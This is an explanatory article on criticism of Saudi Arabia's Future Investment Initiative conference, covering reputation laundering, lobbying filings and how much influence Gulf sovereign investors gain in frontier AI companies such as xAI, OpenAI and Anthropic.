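# Criticism of the Future Investment Initiative as a channel for Gulf influence on frontier AI

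## What the Future Investment Initiative is and what its critics claim

The Future Investment Initiative (FII) is an investment conference that the Saudi state holds in Riyadh, usually in October. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's main sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), started it in 2017 to attract foreign money and attention to Vision 2030, the government's plan to make the economy less dependent on oil. Journalists soon called it "Davos in the Desert", which annoyed the World Economic Forum, the organiser of the annual meeting in Davos. Since 2023 the FII's organisers have also held a smaller summit each year in Miami.

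Heads of state, bank chiefs and, increasingly, technology executives attend Saudi Arabia's Future Investment Initiative conference. Human rights groups object that their presence makes a repressive government look respectable. Other analysts worry about Gulf money and data centres in frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. Together, the two complaints become the claim that the conference is a channel through which the Saudi government uses hospitality to gain influence over frontier AI. Few critics have made this combined argument, and its parts need different evidence.

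### Who runs it

The Riyadh conference existed before the FII Institute, which now runs it and the summits abroad. A royal decree set up the institute, a non-profit foundation with an investment arm, in late October 2019. The institute states on its "about" page that its trustees are also appointed by royal decree. It calls the same board "independent" on a leadership page from June 2026.

The membership gives reason to doubt that word. Yasir Al-Rumayyan, PIF's governor, chairs the nine trustees, who include Saudi Arabia's ambassador to Washington and foreigners such as the former Italian prime minister Matteo Renzi. The six-member executive committee includes two PIF officers and Dina Powell McCormick, the president of Meta, which develops its own AI models. Her seat ties the Institute directly to a large AI developer, though it does not give the Saudi foundation a seat at Meta.

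PIF is the Institute's founding partner, as five rights groups noted in Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia*, a statement they issued before the Miami summit of February 2025. Under the law that PIF publishes, the head of the kingdom's Council of Economic and Development Affairs chairs the fund's board, and a royal order appoints the members. PIF confirms that the chair is Mohammed bin Salman, the crown prince and prime minister. Human Rights Watch calls his control of the fund "unchecked". Whether or not that is accurate, one can conclude that the conference is a state project.

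The Institute itself invests little. In 2021 and 2022 it put $6.3 million into seven companies, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its portfolio includes a maker of fruit-picking robots and a developer of software that reads X-rays. Training a frontier model costs far more than $6.3 million. If the conference matters to frontier AI, it is because people who control larger sums meet there.

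### What happens there

The FII Institute's *FII9 Executive Report* (2025) counts 650 speakers, 246 panels and discussions and 10,200 attendees at the ninth Riyadh edition, in October 2025. The annual report describes the same 10,200 people as "registered attendees", and Richard Attias, the event producer who was then the Institute's acting chief executive, wrote of "more than 9,000 delegates" in his foreword, so the larger number may well be a count of registrations.

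Registration and attendance are easier to tell apart for Miami. During the March 2026 summit, Attias told Semafor that around 1,900 delegates had registered, nearly 60% of them from the United States. FII Institute's *Capital in Motion* (2026) later put attendance at 1,707, from 56 countries, so about one in ten registrants apparently stayed away. Attendance still rose from 1,400 a year earlier, during a war between Iran and the US and Israel that had emptied much of the Gulf's own events calendar.

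The organisers of the Riyadh conference stream its public speeches and panels online. The day before it opens, investors, chief executives and policymakers meet in invitation-only "conclaves", which the Institute describes as unscripted and confidential. The Institute also sells memberships. FII Institute's *2026 Membership Benefits* lists benefits including private meetings, members-only spaces and the chance to "gain insight, influence". Outsiders can find out who attended the conference but rarely what they discussed in private, which limits what anyone can prove about the access it provides.

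The Institute credits the 2025 edition with more than $50 billion in deals across 41 announcements, with AI and data among the four main areas. Its annual report calls these "expected deals". Such announcements can be non-binding memoranda, so the total does not measure money spent. One of the agreements the Institute singled out was between FII and the company preparing Expo 2030 in Riyadh, both Saudi bodies. Attias told The National (2026) that he expected billions of dollars in deals between US and Gulf companies during the week of the 2026 Miami event.

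### From Neom to AI

At the first conference, in 2017, the crown prince sat beside Stephen Schwarzman of the investment firm Blackstone and Masayoshi Son of the technology investor SoftBank to unveil Neom, a $500 billion construction project for a city that would have more robots than people. By 2024 the guest list had broadened. *Wall Street and tech royalty fly to Saudi event amid Mideast war* (Martin, 2024) described the biggest names in finance and technology heading to Riyadh, in a test of their appetite for the kingdom's plan to become a global hub. A year later, Bloomberg's *Saudi Arabia’s New Pitch to Wall Street* (2025) used the headline "Less Neom, More AI" to describe the kingdom's shift in emphasis from construction to AI.

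Speakers at the 2025 conference included Ruth Porat, the president of Alphabet and Google, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer. Friar said OpenAI was "very compute constrained", meaning short of the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run AI models. Tareq Amin, the chief executive of the Saudi company Humain, argued that Saudi Arabia could become the third-largest provider of AI infrastructure, after the United States and China. A company that needs compute and a country eager to supply it would have an ordinary commercial reason to talk even without a conference.

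The crown prince launched Humain in May 2025 as a PIF company. It builds data centres and Arabic-language AI models and invests in foreign AI firms, so it can both supply frontier developers and own shares in them. In November 2026 Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, completed its purchase of 49% of Humain for $2.6 billion, which values the whole company at roughly $5.3 billion. Because Al-Rumayyan both runs PIF and chairs Aramco, the sale did not give Humain an outside owner.

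The Institute's policy work also covers AI. At the 2025 conference it launched a pledge on "inclusive" AI in emerging markets and promoted the Sovereign AI Governance Engine, a Saudi-built software tool that governments can use to draft and simulate AI rules. The Institute plans to expand pilots of the tool and bring regulators together around it. Al-Rumayyan has been less enthusiastic about AI than some of his guests. In his foreword to the 2026 Miami report he called it a tool for making companies more efficient and "not a race". He was more direct about the purpose of the gatherings, saying, "Beyond capital, they create relationships."

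### The postponed tenth edition

War strained those relationships in the autumn of 2026. The organisers had published their speaker list unusually early, with Ray Dalio, Jamie Dimon, Larry Fink and Schwarzman at the top, according to Semafor's *Dimon and Dalio RSVP to Saudi’s flagship investment summit* (2026). Then the Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement in Yemen, escalated their attacks on Saudi Arabia. Strikes killed at least 17 people and shut Riyadh's international airport for a week, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia postpones 'Davos in the Desert' until 2027 amid Houthi attacks* (2026). On 19 October, seven days before the tenth edition was due to open, the organisers postponed it until 2027.

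The organisers said they delayed the tenth Future Investment Initiative so that the anniversary edition could deliver the "full scale, quality, and impact" that guests expected. Xinhua's *FII Institute reschedules 10th Future Investment Initiative to Oct. 2027* (2026) reports that in November the Institute's new chief executive, Princess Maha bint Mishari Al Saud, announced dates of 25 to 28 October 2027 and gave high international participation as the reason for the delay. The next Miami summit is scheduled for 31 March to 2 April 2027, according to Xinhua.

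Press accounts gave more weight to the guests' safety fears. Hoffman and Martin (2026) reported in *Saudi to decide on postponing FII after Wall Street lobbying* that executives had privately raised safety concerns with Al-Rumayyan. Chief executives still felt pressure to attend, according to a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post published as *Saudi Arabia postpones major investment summit to 2027 amid Houthi attacks* (2026). The Hong Kong business daily 信報 relayed a similar Wall Street Journal account in *中東局勢丨利雅德遭襲擊 華爾街高層傳考慮退出「沙漠達沃斯」*. According to the Journal's sources, bankers at JPMorgan and Citigroup were weighing their safety against the risk of offending the host, and executives did not want to be the first to pull out. One said that an option to take part remotely would let everyone avoid being discourteous.

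The official and unofficial versions are broadly consistent, since the conference would not have reached its full scale without its bankers. The financiers' reluctance to cancel first, while the city's airport was under attack, is relevant to the criticism of FII because it suggests that the host has real influence over people who want its business. It is weak evidence about the companies that build AI, however, because the people in these reports were financiers.

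### The chain of claims

Critics argue that drawing presidents and chief executives to the conference makes the Saudi state look like a normal, even sought-after, partner. In their account, people who have shared a stage with Saudi officials then find it easier to meet them again and harder to refuse them. Critics say this access leads to Saudi stakes in AI companies and compute on Saudi soil, which in turn give the state influence over frontier AI.

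The conclusion is weaker if any step in this sequence fails, and the order of the early steps is open to dispute, since perhaps the money comes first. During the 2026 Miami summit, a Semafor columnist wrote that Wall Street's financiers still wanted to sit where Middle Eastern oil money meets Western capitalism, but for now would rather do it from Miami. On that reading, Saudi capital produces both the access and the standing, and FII is only where people seeking that capital gather. Closing the conference would then embarrass the Saudi government but have little effect on its position in AI. Critics who think the conference matters in its own right need to show that it produced meetings, or a willingness to deal, that the money alone would not have produced.

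Critics use "influence", the least precise word in the argument, in at least three senses. One is influence over a company's decisions, such as where an AI developer builds its data centres, who it sells to and what it allows its models to do. Evidence for that would be voting rights, board seats, contract terms, or a decision the company changed under pressure.

It can also mean influence over US policy, such as the export licences that American firms need to ship advanced AI chips to certain buyers abroad. The obvious evidence is the guest list in Miami. President Trump opened the 2025 summit, and the organisers billed him to close the 2026 one, with his son-in-law Jared Kushner and his envoy Steve Witkoff also due to attend. But their attendance could just as easily be a result of US policy as a cause of it. Semafor, citing Bloomberg, quoted a former chief of mission at the US embassy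 in Riyadh who took the presence of Kushner and Witkoff as recognition of Saudi Arabia's importance to American security and prosperity.

The remaining sense is influence over what the public hears, including who gets a platform, what executives praise, and what they leave out. Some of this effort appears in US government filings, because American law requires people who do publicity for foreign principals to disclose it. In an August 2025 pitch on behalf of the FII Institute (2025), publicists offered journalists interviews with Attias on capital, governance and ethics. In promotional material for Miami, included in a January 2026 filing, the FII Institute (2026) calls itself a global non-profit with "one agenda: Impact on Humanity". Such disclosures are routine and lawful. They document an attempt to shape coverage but do not show how well it succeeded.

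Success in one of these senses does not imply success in the others. A fund could hold only non-voting shares, and so have no say in how an AI company behaves, even if the White House was very receptive to its chairman's views.

Among the critics, rights groups argue that the conference improves Saudi Arabia's standing. They call this reputation laundering, the use of events, investments or sponsorship to make an abuser look respectable. Their claims about influence concern American opinion and politics. In a statement also signed by the advocacy group DAWN, Human Rights Watch describes the US investments of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund as a tool of soft power that builds uncritical support for the crown prince. DAWN points to Saudi money that went to Trump's golf resorts and to former senior officials. The statement does not mention AI.

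AI and security analysts mostly start with shareholdings, chips and data centres, and seldom mention FII. Many of them are also writing about Abu Dhabi rather than Saudi Arabia. Abu Dhabi owns MGX, a technology investor with stakes in leading US AI companies, and has its own funds and its own relations with Washington, so what MGX obtains is not evidence of what a Saudi conference achieves. Neither these analysts nor the critics who start with the conference have given much attention to how a meeting in Riyadh or Miami might lead to a shareholding or a data centre contract.

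## The charge that the conference launders Saudi Arabia's reputation

Human rights groups accuse the Saudi government of "whitewashing" and "image laundering" without defining either term. A usable definition has to be narrow, because almost every government wants to look good. In the strict sense, a government launders its reputation when it has a record of serious abuse and pays to associate itself with reputable guests and partners. It tries, and may fail, to make an audience think better of it, or less about the abuse, while leaving the abuse uncorrected.

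Reputation laundering is a waste of money unless the launderer ends up looking respectable. Diplomats often meet governments they despise because they need a ceasefire or a prisoner's release, and they can succeed without making anyone look respectable. Ordinary investment promotion also differs from laundering, because it makes claims about returns, taxes and permits that investors can check.

A conference is harder to judge when investors sign real contracts there but the host keeps its critics out. Real contracts don't rule out reputation laundering, just as a restaurant with real customers can still hide illegal income among its takings. Excluding critics doesn't prove laundering either, since few trade fairs put the host's opponents on stage. The topics kept off the stage matter more. If a state jails its critics and keeps that subject out of a conference where guests praise its reforms,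 the event both promotes business and launders the state's reputation, though nobody can say exactly how much it does of each.

FII is close to that case, and its organisers are open about wanting a better image for the country. In January 2026 the FII Institute's American public relations firm, Prosek Partners, offered podcast hosts an interview with Attias, who it said could explain how "nation branding" now calls for a strong brand "to encourage investment flows" (Prosek Partners, 2026). This shows that improving the country's image is part of FII's purpose, for an ordinary commercial reason, but it doesn't show that the organisers want to hide abuses.

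### The five groups' argument

Human Rights Watch, DAWN and three smaller groups made the fullest version of the charge in a statement issued before the Miami summit of February 2025. They began by tying PIF to serious abuses.

In October 2018 Saudi agents killed Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist who wrote for The Washington Post, inside the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. According to Human Rights Watch, they travelled on planes owned by Sky Prime Aviation, a company that had passed to PIF. DAWN, which Khashoggi founded, says the crown prince had confiscated the fleet from a Saudi businessman. It also says he used PIF to seize the assets of at least 20 companies, and that the state tortured and imprisoned many of the owners.

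Human Rights Watch traces part of the fund's gains to 2017, when Saudi authorities held princes and businessmen in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel and made them give up property. The government presented this as a campaign against corruption. Guyer's *Wall Street Embraces MBS's Money Man* (2024) puts the number of detainees at 200, while *The Hidden Dangers of Saudi Arabia's Trillion-Dollar Investment Fund* (Miami New Times, 2025), a DAWN opinion piece, puts it at nearly 400. Guyer noted that the hotel was receiving the conference's guests again by October 2024.

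Owning the planes does not show that PIF's managers knew what the flight was for, but the groups' argument doesn't depend on that. They need only show that the man who chairs the fund also controls the state that committed the abuses, and that the fund's assets were used in those abuses or came from them, and there is good evidence for both.

The groups also argue that the summit gives prominent guests a stage to support the Saudi government, while no critic of its rights record is due to speak. The programme, FII Institute's *Invest with Purpose* (2025), supports this claim. The organisers gave the Saudi technology minister a session on the kingdom's "AI revolution" and described the country as "the textbook" for a national AI strategy. Other sessions covered sport, bitcoin and quieter oceans. The description of a talk by Jeff Zucker, the former head of CNN, mentioned press freedom, but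 as a general worry of media executives. Journalists from CNN, CNBC, Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal moderated panels and could have asked about Khashoggi.

Critics had more trouble getting into the conference. The organisers told Human Rights Watch that they were "not in a position to address your request at the moment", and DAWN's application was still pending when the groups published. Human Rights Watch arranged a press conference elsewhere in Miami Beach instead.

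The groups conclude from this that attendance helps the government escape scrutiny. This is the weakest step in their argument, because they cite no poll, drop in press coverage or abandoned investigation that they can trace to the conference. There is also evidence that scrutiny continued. The groups used the summit as the occasion for their own statement, and the US Senate was investigating PIF in 2023 and 2024, while the Miami event was becoming established. According to DAWN, PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, declined to testify until the senators issued a subpoena, and several consultancies defied their subpoenas, saying they feared the crown prince would jail their staff. If that is right, the fund's power to punish people hindered the senators more than its hospitality did.

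The groups do not plainly ask companies to boycott the summit. They want guests to investigate PIF's record before doing business with it and to speak publicly about Saudi abuses. They also tell companies to avoid improving the reputation of officials credibly accused of serious abuses, and to suspend dealings with the fund where serious harm is unavoidable. These requests can conflict over whether to attend. Executives who criticise the host on stage meet the request to speak out, but those who talk only about interest rates probably help the officials' reputation. Human Rights Watch is blunter in the summary of its research on PIF, where it tells companies to sever ties with the fund "for good".

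### The boycott and the return

The October 2018 conference opened three weeks after Khashoggi's death and was a disaster for its hosts. Executives mostly from Russia and Saudi Arabia filled the slots meant for Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan and Dara Khosrowshahi of Uber, according to Axios' *Davos in the Desert's epic flop*. The event drew attention to the killing and brought the Saudi war in Yemen back into the headlines. Axios thought that either Saudi money would become toxic or the outrage would pass and business would return to normal.

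Business mostly went back to normal. Guyer writes that finance executives kept making deals with the kingdom in the months after the murder, but quietly. In October 2024, Larry Fink of BlackRock, Stephen Schwarzman of Blackstone and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, attended in Riyadh, and Elon Musk appeared by video. Khosrowshahi was on the Miami programme in February 2025 to talk about the future of transport. Dimon was in the line-up for March 2026, according to The Circuit's *PIF’s Al-Rumayyan, Mubadala’s Al Mubarak lead fans from Gulf*.

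The conference's failure in 2018 suggests that it later showed executives had returned to Saudi Arabia, rather than bringing them back. In 2018 the Saudis had the same event and much the same money, but they could not attract enough speakers. Uber's chief executive stayed away even though the Saudis had already invested heavily in the company. By 2025, executives risked less by appearing in public beside Saudi officials.

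President Biden and PIF did much to make doing business with Saudi Arabia less damaging to a company's reputation. Biden had promised to make the country a "pariah", but in 2022 he visited and bumped fists with the crown prince, which Guyer says gave American business permission to go "all in". PIF also kept investing. Guyer found that it had backed firms linked to Schwarzman and Schmidt, and BlackRock received $5 billion from it for a new investment platform. Even DAWN, in its opinion piece, credits the recovery of the government's image to PIF's deals and Biden's repair of relations, not to the conference.

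The conference may still have a smaller effect by showing executives that others are attending. An executive who sees Fink and Schwarzman on stage learns that going no longer carries much of a penalty, and the next executive learns it from him. A large public gathering spreads that news faster than a string of private meetings. Bankers were reluctant to be the first to withdraw from the 2026 conference, even with Riyadh under attack, which suggests that guests watch one another. But this would only speed up a return that had other causes, and nobody has measured by how much.

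The technology industry's return fits the same pattern. At the 2024 conference, Google's Ruth Porat sat on a panel with Al-Rumayyan, and PIF announced a partnership with Google Cloud. On 14 November, Porat handed him a business association's award for "values in practice" at a gala on Wall Street. Guyer asked to attend and learned that the gala was closed to journalists. The award gave Al-Rumayyan standing in New York independently of the conference, though the panel in Riyadh may have made the invitation easier to arrange.

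### Trump in Miami

Political leaders came back too. When President Trump spoke at the FII Institute's Miami summit on 19 February 2025, he called it an honour to be the first American president to address the Institute. *Donald Trump brings weight of the presidency to Saudis’ Miami business conference* (Miami Herald, 2025) said his presence suggested the Saudis had "at least partly succeeded" in diverting attention from human rights. The Institute cited the speech in a press release as evidence of its role as a leading convener.

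Two days later, Al-Rumayyan used the closing session to publicly ask the US government, whose president had opened the event, to ease restrictions on PIF's investments. He said that 40% of PIF's foreign investments were in American companies and that the share "could have been much more" without US rules he described as barriers. He hoped the new administration would see these restrictions "ironed out", The Circuit reported. Saudi Gazette's *PIF seeks to expand US investments despite restrictions, says governor Al-Rumayyan* (2025) gave a similar account. Trump already wanted Saudi Arabia to invest $1 trillion in the United States, so a later change in the rules would not show that the speech had persuaded anyone.

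In March 2026 Trump told the summit that this was his "second address to the conference as President", according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks and a Question-and-Answer Session at the Future Investment Initiative* (2026). The office indexes the speech under more than 60 subjects, including AI, Saudi trade and Saudi security cooperation, but not human rights. Miami Herald (2026) reported that Trump called the crown prince a "fantastic man" and that Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff described the prince as "a really good friend".

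The hosts could not control what Trump said, though. According to The Express Tribune's *Trump says Saudi leadership ‘has to be nice’ to him* (2026), he said in the same speech that the crown prince had not expected to be "kissing my a**", which is publicity few governments would pay for. Trump had given the crown prince more useful praise in the Oval Office in November 2025, when he called the prince's record "incredible in terms of human rights", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia* (2025). No rights group would accept that description, and the crown prince received it at an ordinary state meeting, not at the conference. Semafor treated the 2026 summit as a demonstration of how intertwined the two countries already were, which suggests that the summit displayed their ties more than it created them.

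### What the foreign-agent filings show

At least three firms have mentioned FII in their foreign-agent filings with the Justice Department, and they don't all work for the same client.

Richard Attias & Associates, which produces the event, registered for the FII Institute. Attias founded and chairs the firm, and he also chaired the executive committee of the Institute, its client. The firm's *Supplemental Statement* (2025) reports that the Institute paid it $5,640,017 in the six months to July 2025, and that all of the money went to event contractors. The firm also declared that it had engaged in political activity, a broad category that includes attempts to influence any section of the American public on US foreign policy.

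An appendix records telephone contacts with Trump, Witkoff, Kushner and OpenAI's Sarah Friar, but it is almost certainly the speaker list copied into a form, and it does not show that anyone lobbied OpenAI. Every call has the same date, 19 February 2025, and the same purpose, "event programming". The people whom Richard Attias & Associates supposedly telephoned also include the Saudi ambassador, Al-Rumayyan and Attias himself.

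Prosek Partners also works for the Institute, which it named as its foreign principal in a July 2024 filing (Prosek Partners, 2024). The firm's emails give better evidence of an effort to use attendance to gain standing. On 19 November 2025, the day after the Oval Office meeting, it offered an editor an exclusive opinion piece by Attias about the meeting (Prosek Partners, 2025). One of its January podcast pitches mentioned that "even President Trump" had attended the Miami summit. One recipient replied that Attias was "a legend". In March, the firm invited someone the filing does not name to moderate a panel (Prosek Partners, 2026).

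The remaining firm, USSA International of New York, acts for PIF, not the Institute. It distributed a notice from PIF (2026) that the fund would take part in the 2026 summit as founding partner. Its contract, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit B to Registration Statement* (2026), lists forecast fees totalling about 55 million for "investment research and support services". The fee table gives no currency. That total is not a reliable measure of what was spent on promoting the conference.

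### Surveillance and censored chatbots

The concern specific to AI is that companies courted at events like FII will help a state that jails people for online posts identify more of these people, or build chatbots that omit information about the jailings. Guyer cites two women whom Saudi courts sentenced over tweets, Nourah al-Qahtani to 45 years and Salma al-Shehab to 34, and a cartoonist who received 23 years. In February 2025, DAWN acknowledged that the government had recently freed a handful of prisoners, but considered the number far too small.

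The partnerships are also real. PIF said its agreement with Google Cloud would "advance AI research in Arabic-language models". At the 2026 Miami summit, Humain announced a marketplace for business AI agents with Turing, a firm that tests and adapts models. Neither announcement concerns policing, and Arabic speakers have good reason to want better models in their language.

Critics fear that the same skills could next be used for surveillance and censorship. A language model can read millions of posts and pick out irony or veiled criticism that a keyword search would miss. A developer can train a chatbot on examples of polite refusal, or put a filter in front of it, so that it changes the subject when a user asks about Khashoggi. Engineers widely use these methods to remove spam and block dangerous advice, so a company does nothing wrong merely by having them. Neither Guyer nor the five groups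 identify a case in which a conference guest's company built a surveillance tool or a censored chatbot for the Saudi state.

Researchers could investigate the worry about chatbots fairly easily by putting the same political questions in Arabic to Saudi and foreign models and comparing the answers. Surveillance is harder to investigate, because police rarely explain how they found a post and the contracts are seldom public. None of the sentences Guyer describes required advanced AI. The likely danger is that AI would let a state that now punishes a few conspicuous critics notice nearly all of them.

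Guests' remarks about Saudi technology are also relevant to the charge. In Miami in 2026, Meta's Dina Powell McCormick cited the 90% of people in Saudi Arabia who use WhatsApp, which Meta owns, as a sign of the country's readiness for AI. The FII Institute's summary includes nothing from her about the punishment Saudis can face for what they post online, though the Institute's own editors wrote it and may have left out some of what she said.

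### The case for attending

Supporters of engagement can point to changes that even DAWN calls "undeniably remarkable". Saudi women can drive, the state has dropped the compulsory hijab and much of the segregation of the sexes, and the country has cinemas and concerts. Supporters can argue that foreign investors give the government a reason to continue and bring jobs to the young Saudis a boycott would hurt first. Kushner told the 2026 summit that he thought every country should have a business plan like Vision 2030 when he first saw it.

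DAWN answers that political repression got worse while social life got freer. Human Rights Watch says it found "zero evidence" that PIF's projects had advanced Saudis' economic, social and cultural rights. That is a sweeping finding about a fund of nearly a trillion dollars, and defenders could fairly ask what would count as evidence. But King Salman ordered an end to the ban on women driving in September 2017, a month before the first FII. That makes it harder to credit the conference with the reforms, which may have been more a reason for guests to attend than a result of their attendance.

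Attias's defence of the conference does not depend on reform. Opening the main sessions in Miami in March 2026, with the Strait of Hormuz closed and the Gulf at war, he said such gatherings were "not a luxury, they are a necessity", because progress happens when people meet and share perspectives. He has a point, since ministers, envoys and the people who finance oil and shipping do need to talk when a war disrupts both, and they will talk more frankly if nobody demands a public denunciation first. On stage, however, Semafor found that Saudi officials had almost nothing to say about the war and that Al-Rumayyan barely acknowledged it. The useful conversations may have been private. Attias's argument would be more persuasive if the organisers had let in the people who asked to come and disagree.

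Another reply is that attending the conference does not mean endorsing the host. Bankers deal with many governments they do not support, and a journalist can moderate a panel without working for the host. Trump's joke about the crown prince shows that a guest, at least a very powerful one, can embarrass the host from its own stage. These points are a fair defence of a guest's motives, but they do less to answer the charge of laundering, which concerns how the host uses the guest's attendance. Within a year, Prosek was citing Trump's attendance to podcast producers. A guest who wants to attend without giving the host that help could mention the prisoners, as the five groups asked.

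## Whether Gulf money buys influence over AI companies

Executives who meet Saudi officials at the conference may later take Gulf money, but an investor with no vote or board seat gets a share of the company's gains without a formal say in its decisions. Such an investor can still have leverage if the company will need its money again soon and the managers want to avoid upsetting it.

Critics who say AI companies enrich dictators only need to show that the dictators own shares. Critics who say a Gulf state controls an AI company have to show that it has votes, board seats or contractual vetoes. Those who say a company softens its policies or keeps quiet to please an investor need evidence of leverage, which is harder to find because companies rarely have to disclose it. Critics of FII also have to show that the money came through the conference.

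### Where companies announced their Saudi deals

The table lists the main Saudi AI deals since 2024 and the event at or around which the partners announced each one. The sizes are the partners' own figures, and most describe plans rather than money spent. Humain was the Saudi party to every deal except the Google Cloud deal, which PIF signed, and the Groq deal, which predated Humain.

| Partner | Deal and stated size | Where the partners announced it |
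| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Cloud | AI hub in Saudi Arabia | FII, Riyadh, October 2024 |
| Groq | $1.5 billion for AI computing | LEAP technology fair, Riyadh, February 2025 |
| Nvidia | Chips for up to 500 megawatts of data centres | US-Saudi forum, Riyadh, May 2025 |
| AMD | Up to $10 billion over five years | US-Saudi forum, Riyadh, May 2025 |
| Amazon Web Services | More than $5 billion for an "AI zone" | US-Saudi forum, Riyadh, May 2025 |
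| AirTrunk | Data-centre campus, about $3 billion | FII, Riyadh, October 2025 |
| Qualcomm | Chips for 200 megawatts of data centres | FII, Riyadh, October 2025 |
| xAI | 500-megawatt data centre | US-Saudi forum, Washington, November 2025 |
| AMD and Cisco | Joint venture, up to 1 gigawatt by 2030 | US-Saudi forum, Washington, November 2025 |
| xAI | $3 billion purchase of shares | Humain press release, February 2026 |

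Companies announced most of the largest deals at the two US-Saudi forums, which coincided with President Trump's visit to Riyadh in May 2025 and the crown prince's visit to Washington that November. This makes commercial sense, because a company that needs a US export licence has more to gain from an event with the president, whose government grants the licence, than from a conference. Google is the only frontier developer among the FII partners in the table, and its deal was for cloud services. Humain announced the list's only share purchase in a press release.

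However, partners may announce a deal somewhere other than where they negotiated it. Qualcomm and Humain had signed a preliminary memorandum around the May forum, five months before they announced a firmer plan at FII. The conference may also have helped with deals it was not credited for. It closed about three weeks before the Washington forum, and its private conclaves leave no public record.

Funding talks can take place months before an investment is announced. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed funding with Abu Dhabi's MGX during a tour of the Middle East in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Held Funding Talks With MGX During Mideast Tour* (2025). The talks preceded that year's FII, and MGX's investment did not become public until February 2026.

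To show that FII is the channel, critics would need diaries, emails or a negotiator willing to say that a deal began there. From the announcements alone, the conference looks like one of a series of meetings, and a less important one than a visit by a president or a crown prince.

### Humain's stake in xAI

The clearest Saudi holding in frontier AI is Humain's stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI's $20 billion funding round, as The Circuit's *Saudi Arabia’s Humain took $3 billion stake in xAI* confirms. The deal closed just before SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in early February 2026, and Humain's holding became SpaceX shares.

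Humain supplied 15% of the round, but its $3 billion would have bought only about 1.3% of xAI, which press reports valued at about $230 billion at the time. After the merger, Humain held about 0.24% of a combined company worth $1.25 trillion, according to a Bloomberg estimate relayed by EnterpriseAM. The stake was still worth about $3 billion.

SpaceX began trading in June 2026 at a market value of $1.78 trillion. If Humain kept its shares, they were then worth around $4 billion. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Gulf Investors Shape Wall Street’s Biggest-Ever IPO* (2026) called Gulf investors the "backbone" of the $75 billion offering, though the newspaper is Saudi-owned and had reason to welcome their role. An investor who supplies much of the money in a public offering still gets only the votes attached to the shares it buys.

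In its press release, Humain called itself a "significant minority shareholder", a phrase that does not specify any rights. An investor can negotiate a board seat, a veto or access to private information whatever the size of its stake, so a small stake does not rule these out. Without such a contract, an investor with 0.24% of the shares cannot outvote Musk or any other major shareholder.

Humain probably has more leverage as a business partner than as a shareholder. It plans to host a data centre for xAI and to spread xAI's Grok models through Saudi Arabia. EnterpriseAM noted that this gives xAI a major customer while Grok trails ChatGPT. xAI's managers might hesitate to offend a customer and landlord, even one that owned no shares. Humain also depends on xAI, because it needs models and tenants for its data centres.

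### Emirati and Qatari money

Gulf money in the other leading AI companies comes mostly from Saudi Arabia's neighbours. MGX has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, has invested in Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs MGX, so critics can fairly treat its holdings as the state's, but the UAE is competing with Saudi Arabia to become the region's AI power.

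MGX has made large investments in AI companies. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that it helped lead a $122 billion round at OpenAI, which it had already backed several times. MGX also joined the xAI round in which Humain took part. At Anthropic, it co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026, joined a $65 billion round a few months later, and bought more shares when the company listed on Nasdaq in November.

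Co-leading a round may give an investor less influence than the term suggests. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) put MGX's planned contribution in February at hundreds of millions of dollars. If that figure was right, MGX supplied at most about 3% of the $30 billion round. EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic* names four other co-leads, all American investment firms.

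MGX's whole stake is larger than that one purchase. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the fund had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the 19 November closing price of $97.17. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a block of 846.8 million shares was about 5% of Anthropic, which implies some 17 billion shares in total, worth about $1.6 trillion at that price. MGX's stake must be worth more than its gain, so the fund probably owns at least 1% of the company. Google held roughly 14% before the listing, according to Fortune (2026).

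Although Saudi Arabia runs FII, the UAE has gained more exposure to frontier developers. This suggests that a Gulf state does not need the conference to invest in these companies. Large sums and a willingness to keep investing seem to be enough.

### Anthropic's refusal and Amodei's memo

In March 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for the 8% stake in the company that the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling. One of CNBC's sources said Anthropic executives had cited national security, according to The Block. Anthropic's founders were not running the sale but had the right to reject investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*.

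The refusal was narrower than some later accounts suggest. Semafor wrote that Anthropic had at first ruled out the region's money on moral and security grounds. Anthropic did keep the Saudis out of the sale of the FTX shares, but the largest buyer was a company belonging to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund and one of MGX's founders. UAE Perspectives' *MGX Co-Leads $30 Billion Anthropic Funding Round* (2026) also dates Mubadala's investment to 2024.

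In a July 2025 memo that WIRED obtained, Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He argued that the Gulf had perhaps $100 billion or more to invest, and that without access to it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He added that rivals were already willing to train their largest models in the Gulf, which put Anthropic at a disadvantage. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote, as quoted in The American Bazaar.

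Anthropic's CEO conceded that Gulf investments would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was too hard a rule for a business to follow. He also worried that an implied promise of money in later rounds could give investors some soft power over the company. He proposed accepting only narrow, purely financial investments and refusing anything else the investors asked for.

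The memo's main distinction is between taking Gulf capital and building large data centres in the Gulf. Amodei opposed the data centres because they would put part of the AI supply chain in the hands of authoritarian governments, which could use it for military power or to pressure democracies. On this view, a shareholder profits without getting the technology.

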